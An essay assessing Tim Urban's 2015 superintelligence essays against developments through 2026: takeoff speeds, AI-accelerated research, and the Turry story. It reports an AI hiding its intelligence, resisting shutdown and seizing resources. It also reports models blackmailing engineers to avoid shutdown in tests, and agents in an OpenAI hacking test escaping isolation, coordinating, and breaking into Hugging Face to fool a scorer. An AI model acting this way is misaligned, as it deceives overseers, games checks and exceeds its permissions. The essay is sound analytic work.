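If the first doubling takes 12 months and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, which never exceeds 24 months. The tenth doubling takes about 17 hours. Some physical limit would eventually stop a real machine, but that limit might be far above human level. If each doubling instead takes 25 per cent longer than the one before, the machine keeps improving, but the tenth doubling takes seven and a half years. The machine is improving itself in both cases, so recursive self-improvement doesn't guarantee an explosion.

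The right-hand column shows what would happen if each step were harder than the last, as the sceptics argue. The 90-minute scenario only works if they are wrong, because a machine would have to double its intelligence about 17 times, or once every five minutes, to become 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

### How long the human range took

In October 2021 an OpenAI language model scored 55 per cent on a set of maths problems for schoolchildren, on which a small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. AI therefore took about five years to go from below the level of an ordinary ten-year-old in mathematics to helping with the hardest problems in the field. Chess programs took around 30 years to go from club level to beating the world champion in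 1997.

Five years is a short time to cross a range that seems enormous to us, as Bostrom predicted, but it is far longer than Urban's "brief instant". Several generations of models appeared in that time, and hundreds of millions of people used the mediocre ones.

Scores on individual tests have risen faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all of it, while the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, which the test's makers verified, but it used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent to 97.6 per cent in 14 months. These figures probably exaggerate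 the general pace, because people design such tests to be just out of reach of current models, and developers then work hard on whatever the tests measure.

AI's record on ordinary paid work is weaker than its record in number theory. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025 and 41.3 per cent in November 2026. This is a huge improvement, but the best agent still fell short on most projects, which is too often for a freelancer to keep clients.

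*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this uneven profile "jagged", meaning that models perform like experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an AI that Anthropic put in charge of a small shop. It invented payment details, sold metal cubes without checking what they cost, and told a customer it would be waiting in a navy blazer and a red tie. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but their abilities are still very uneven.

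A single staircase can't represent such a system, because its abilities would be on several steps at once. This weakens Urban's picture of a machine that first seems like a clever animal, then like a stupid person, and then suddenly like a genius. But it may strengthen his conclusion that human-level AI won't stay at human level for long. If AGI has to match people at every intellectual task, it arrives only when its weakest ability reaches human level, and by then its strongest may be far beyond ours.

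### AI doing AI research

The third route has come much further than Muehlhauser's "almost nobody" suggested. In the first part of *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August its agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every working day of a human researcher. But people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

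OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows the same unevenness within research. In October the agents finished, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the extremes, with the agents succeeding at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but failing at 75 per cent of the work on the code that serves models to users.

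METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt to measure how much AI speeds up progress, which is different from whether it can do research tasks. METR, an independent evaluation group, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

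These conclusions are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. On the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) argued that the public data points fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a more moderate acceleration. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) noted that OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI and changing far more code than in the summer, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If discoveries come from experiments, much of that extra code may not be contributing much.

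Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90 per cent to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A better training method can apparently nearly double the pace with little help from AI researchers, and the pace may then stay constant.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's finding is more alarming than it sounds. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square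 root of the researchers' work, and tripling the pace takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that doubling the overall pace takes four to nine times as much work. She then raises this to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

Anthropic's staff say they get about 12 times as much done with the internal models, which fits. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the true speed-up at only about 1.55 times.

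Cotra's last adjustment is another form of the sceptics' argument. She accepts that ideas get harder to find, so AI has to keep adding more research work just to hold the new pace, but she worries that it will add more than that. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

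Mowshowitz thinks this puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. In December 2025, the group's new model put full automation of coding several years later than its old one had, partly because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's estimate is directly relevant to that assumption, and Cotra thinks it suggests much earlier dates than the group has projected.

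The companies are taking the possibility seriously. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in reply to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that labs should agree on limits to pretraining loss. Both companies benefit from seeming close to a breakthrough, but they have also given outsiders data they used to keep secret.

METR's result makes the outcome in the table's sceptics' column less likely for the near future, since Anthropic's models should have been improving more slowly if difficulty were the stronger factor. The result doesn't show which of the other two columns is right. If the pace doubles once and then holds, growth is ordinary exponential growth, and one year of data doesn't show whether the pace will double again. Even Cotra's extrapolation is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, because it takes months.

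Muehlhauser objected to Urban's 90-minute story, arguing that a lot of learning requires waiting for slow processes in the world, and that even a one-second experiment is slow for a computer. Training is slow too. Doing 10^26 calculations in 90 minutes would take nearly 19 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, all running at their theoretical peak. For a takeoff that fast, Urban's machine would have to make most of its 17 doublings without training a new model.

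## Why AI would be dangerous and who would build it

Before he started reading about AI, Urban couldn't see how it could be dangerous. People design the machines, he thought, so they could build in safeguards or cut the power. He uses the story of Turry, the handwriting machine, to explain what changed his mind.

### The handwriting machine

In the second part of the essay, published on Wait But Why, Urban tells the story of Turry, an AI that a 15-person start-up called Robotica builds to write marketing notes that look handwritten. Turry practises a single message, "We love our customers". It photographs each attempt, compares it with thousands of samples, and learns from the resulting rating of good or bad. It is programmed to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep improving.

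Turry improves fast, and then gets better at improving. One day it asks for samples of casual English. The engineers know that competitors are close behind, so they break a safety rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. Turry uses the hour to trick people into helping it make self-copying nanobots, which spread across the planet. A month later, the nanobots release poison gas, and everyone on Earth dies within a day. Turry then covers the Earth with stacks of notes and sends out probes to write more of them elsewhere.

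Unlike the evil machines in films, Turry doesn't hate people any more than people hate the hair they cut off. Muehlhauser, who was tired of explaining this even to AI scientists, thanked Urban for making it clear. Urban also considered what would happen if a tyrant or terrorist group built the first ASI, but reported that most experts expected such people to lose control of it just as anyone else would.

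The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A machine could therefore become brilliant and still have writing notes as its only goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combined this with the instrumental convergence thesis, that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Turry would write fewer notes if somebody switched it off or changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also needs energy and atoms, and it could take the atoms from people. The engineers would intervene if they knew all this, so Turry hides its intelligence and acts friendly until they can no longer stop it.

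This is a good argument about a machine with one fixed goal and enough power to carry out any plan. But orthogonality is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't show which goals real machines will have. Instrumental convergence is the claim that survival and resources are useful to almost any agent, but killing everyone may not be the best way to get them, especially for a machine that still depends on people for electricity and repairs. Urban makes a much stronger claim than either thesis when he writes that "almost any AI will default to Unfriendly" unless its makers code it carefully to avoid this. The experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose answers he also reports, put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at 31 per cent on average.

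### Where an AI's goals come from

Urban's conclusion depends on the two theses and on a claim about how machines acquire goals. He says an AI's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be", and gives the example of a satnav, whose goal is to find the most efficient route. Muehlhauser replied that most AI programs had no goals. Apple's Siri, as far as he could tell, followed a long list of rules for answering different requests. But he expected goals to matter more as machines became more autonomous, because nobody can write a rule for every situation. The operator of a Predator drone gives it a destination, and the drone works out how to get there. Today's AI agents work similarly, since a user sets a task and the agent plans the steps.

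The word "programmed" has aged worse. Developers train a language model rather than writing its goals in code, then run tests to find out how it behaves. Nate Soares of MIRI, Yudkowsky's co-author, describes such systems as "grown rather than crafted" in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He says that when ChatGPT began to flatter its users too much, OpenAI couldn't go into the model and fix the fault. It told the model to stop, which largely didn't work, and eventually withdrew that version.

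Robotica's mistake is to choose a bad goal for Turry, which then pursues that goal as intended. Soares has a different fear, that developers can't reliably give an AI the goal they choose, even if they choose well. This problem could also arise in Urban's story. Turry learns from ratings, so it might have learned either to write good notes or to get good ratings by any available means. Urban never considers the second possibility, but much of the trouble with real systems has been of that kind.

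The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the idea that a brilliant machine would have a simple goal. In a talk given in Zagreb in October 2016 and published on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence*, he accepted several of Bostrom's premises, including that minds far cleverer than ours are possible. But he argued that a complex mind is likely to have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent. He also cited a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft.

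MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* compares the machine to a corporation, which may have a complicated organisation and still pursue the simple goal of maximising its value. If a machine judges plans by how many paperclips they will produce, it will prefer building a factory to writing poetry, however well somebody argues for the poetry. MIRI adds that complicated goals needn't be humane. A lazy machine, like Cegłowski's roommate, might well be safer, but companies can make more money from one that does more.

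The example of the corporation shows that a complex system can have a simple goal, but not that training an AI will produce such a goal. Language models don't appear to have a single overriding goal, so in this respect they seem more like Cegłowski's minds than like Turry. They could still be dangerous, because a system with many motives can have bad ones.

### Wishes taken literally

Urban's examples of badly chosen goals resemble fairy tales about wishes. If an AI's goal is to make people happy, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. If the goal is to make them smile, it paralyses their faces into permanent smiles, and if the goal is to end hunger, it kills everyone. But people now give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, and the systems usually do what the user meant, so a chatbot asked how to end hunger will talk about crops and food aid.

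Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models' understanding of what people want is evidence that making AI safe is easier than MIRI had thought. An AI assistant can fail because its instructions don't capture what the user wants, or because it pursues a different goal. Barnett thinks MIRI expected both problems to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares showed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have understood when to stop filling the cauldron. It could also judge whether outcomes were good or bad about as well as an ordinary person, and tell people its answer.

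MIRI's researchers replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand us. They thought the hard part was making it care. It could understand what we want and still not act on it, just as people know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway. Barnett accepts that MIRI always said making it care was the hard part, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He argues that MIRI also used to present getting a machine to understand us as a serious problem. One MIRI researcher has conceded that machines learned to handle language earlier than he and Yudkowsky expected.

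Urban's text fits both sides. Turry understands people better than they understand themselves, so it doesn't kill anyone through a misunderstanding. In the examples about wishes, though, the wording causes the disaster, and Urban tries to prevent it with better wording. Those examples have aged badly as a description of how AI goes wrong. The argument about caring has aged better. Soares points out that chatbots recommend sleep when asked what to tell someone who shows signs of psychosis, yet some have encouraged such people's delusions in long conversations.

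Soares isn't reassured that today's models mostly behave helpfully, because they might care about the right things or about something else that happened to earn good ratings in training. He compares this with our taste for sugar and fat, which kept our ancestors healthy until people invented fast food. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to his and Yudkowsky's book, argues that current models are more reassuring than that, because their good behaviour already carries over to some situations unlike their training. The main disagreement is whether it will carry over to far more powerful systems. Nobody can test that yet, but researchers can test smaller steps in that direction.

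### How today's systems behave

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. This looks a lot like Turry's self-preservation, but the researchers had designed the scenario to be striking. One said they wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). The test shows that a model can behave this way, but it is little evidence of how often one would in normal use.

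Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train the behaviour out of older Claude models. In their most useful training examples, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. In the test, the model itself faced the dilemma, yet its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on examples close to the test also improved the test score, but didn't improve the results of separate audits. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, says that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the test. This is good evidence that training can teach something more general than how to pass one test, but weaker evidence about how models would act in real emergencies, partly because newer models may recognise such a well-known scenario as a test.

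The most serious evidence on the other side comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

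The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in anyway. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

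Some of this closely matches Urban's argument. The agents had an ordinary goal, and deception and a break-in became steps towards it. Knowing that the attack was wrong didn't stop them, which supports the distinction between understanding and caring. But they showed little of Turry's interest in survival. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and several ended their runs early as a result. They were also trying to fool a scorer rather than hide from people. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), published before the details of the attack emerged, found that agents often deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of none that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

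Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks the agents could easily have hidden from human investigators if they had tried. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she writes, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is a personal impression, and it is hard to say what the rest would involve. The 1,200 agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, although most of the others may never have found the messages. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the problem isn't limited to one laboratory.

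In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the safeguards and the training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

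If limited ability is the main protection, it will weaken as the models improve. Turry, too, was harmless at first because its abilities were limited. Urban wrote that it started out Friendly and later turned Unfriendly, but Muehlhauser corrected him: as the terms are usually used, a machine that becomes dangerous once it is strong enough was Unfriendly from the start.

### Robotica and the real builders

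Urban thought many ways of building innovative AI needed little capital, so governments, terrorists and "stealth tech companies" could do it unmonitored. This was reasonable in 2015, because the network that won the main image-recognition contest of 2012 was trained on two gaming graphics cards.

Building AI has since become far more expensive. A training run of 10^26 calculations on NVIDIA's H100 chips, working at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would take about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, far more than most 15-person start-ups could afford. The final run is only a small part of total spending, which includes experiments, salaries and the computers that serve users. According to The Next Web, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies that it spent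 about $21 billion in three months.

A few very rich, well-known companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest models. Muehlhauser had suggested that people could notice even a secret project by tracking about 500 leading researchers. He wrote that a lot of people in AI would notice if somebody like Ilya Sutskever went underground. In 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. People noticed, and investors gave the company $1 billion when it had about ten employees, fewer than Urban's fictional startup Robotica.

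Urban was partly right about secrecy. The companies are famous, but their best models often aren't public. An internal prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't run their own tests on it. He was also partly right that AI would spread beyond anyone's control. The best models with downloadable weights are only some months behind the leaders, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify them in private, which is much cheaper than building a new model.

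In Urban's story, Robotica breaks a rule that all AI companies follow, against connecting a self-learning AI to the internet. The real industry has had no such rule. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and took it down within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT access to the web in 2023, months after its release. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so the rule in the story might not have covered ChatGPT. But AI companies now sell agents designed to act online. OpenAI tried to keep the agents in its hacking test off the internet, but they got online without persuading an engineer to connect them.

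### The race and the single winner

Urban correctly expected AI developers to race each other at top speed for money, power and fame, and to leave safety for later. He also noticed that there was far more money in building AI than in making it safe.

Urban thought this would be fine if only the cautious people of Anxious Avenue were building ASI. He didn't foresee how many of them would join the race to build it. Musk, whose warnings he quoted, co-founded OpenAI 11 months after the essay appeared and started another AI company in 2023. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Their fears may have made the companies more careful than they would otherwise have been, but also increased the number of competitors.

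The claim that the race would have one winner came from Bostrom. If takeoff is fast, the first ASI might need a lead of only a few days to suppress every competitor and rule the world as what he calls a singleton. So far the leading companies have stayed close together. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November 2026, and neither is far enough ahead to shut out the other.

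This doesn't refute Bostrom, whose claim is about machines that already improve themselves quickly. If the pace of progress doubles, a three-month lead is twice as large an advance. If takeoff takes years, rivals will probably have time to copy or rediscover whatever put the leader ahead, but if it takes months, a lead of the present size might be enough to win. The winner also needn't be a single mind like Turry. MIRI had told Cegłowski to picture a rack of computers as several villages of Einsteins, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already dividing up the work.

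### Who is talking about AI

Urban's joking alternative title for the series included the words "I don't get why everyone isn't talking about this". In 2015 the complaint was fair. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, we wouldn't just tell them to call when they got here, yet we were treating AI more or less that way.

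That complaint would be hard to make now. More than a billion people use AI, and the attack on Hugging Face was mainstream news. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a warning shot and said AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their tests. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Much of the public argument, though, is about jobs. Urban mentioned unemployment only in passing and told his readers that the one thing they should obsess over was existential risk.
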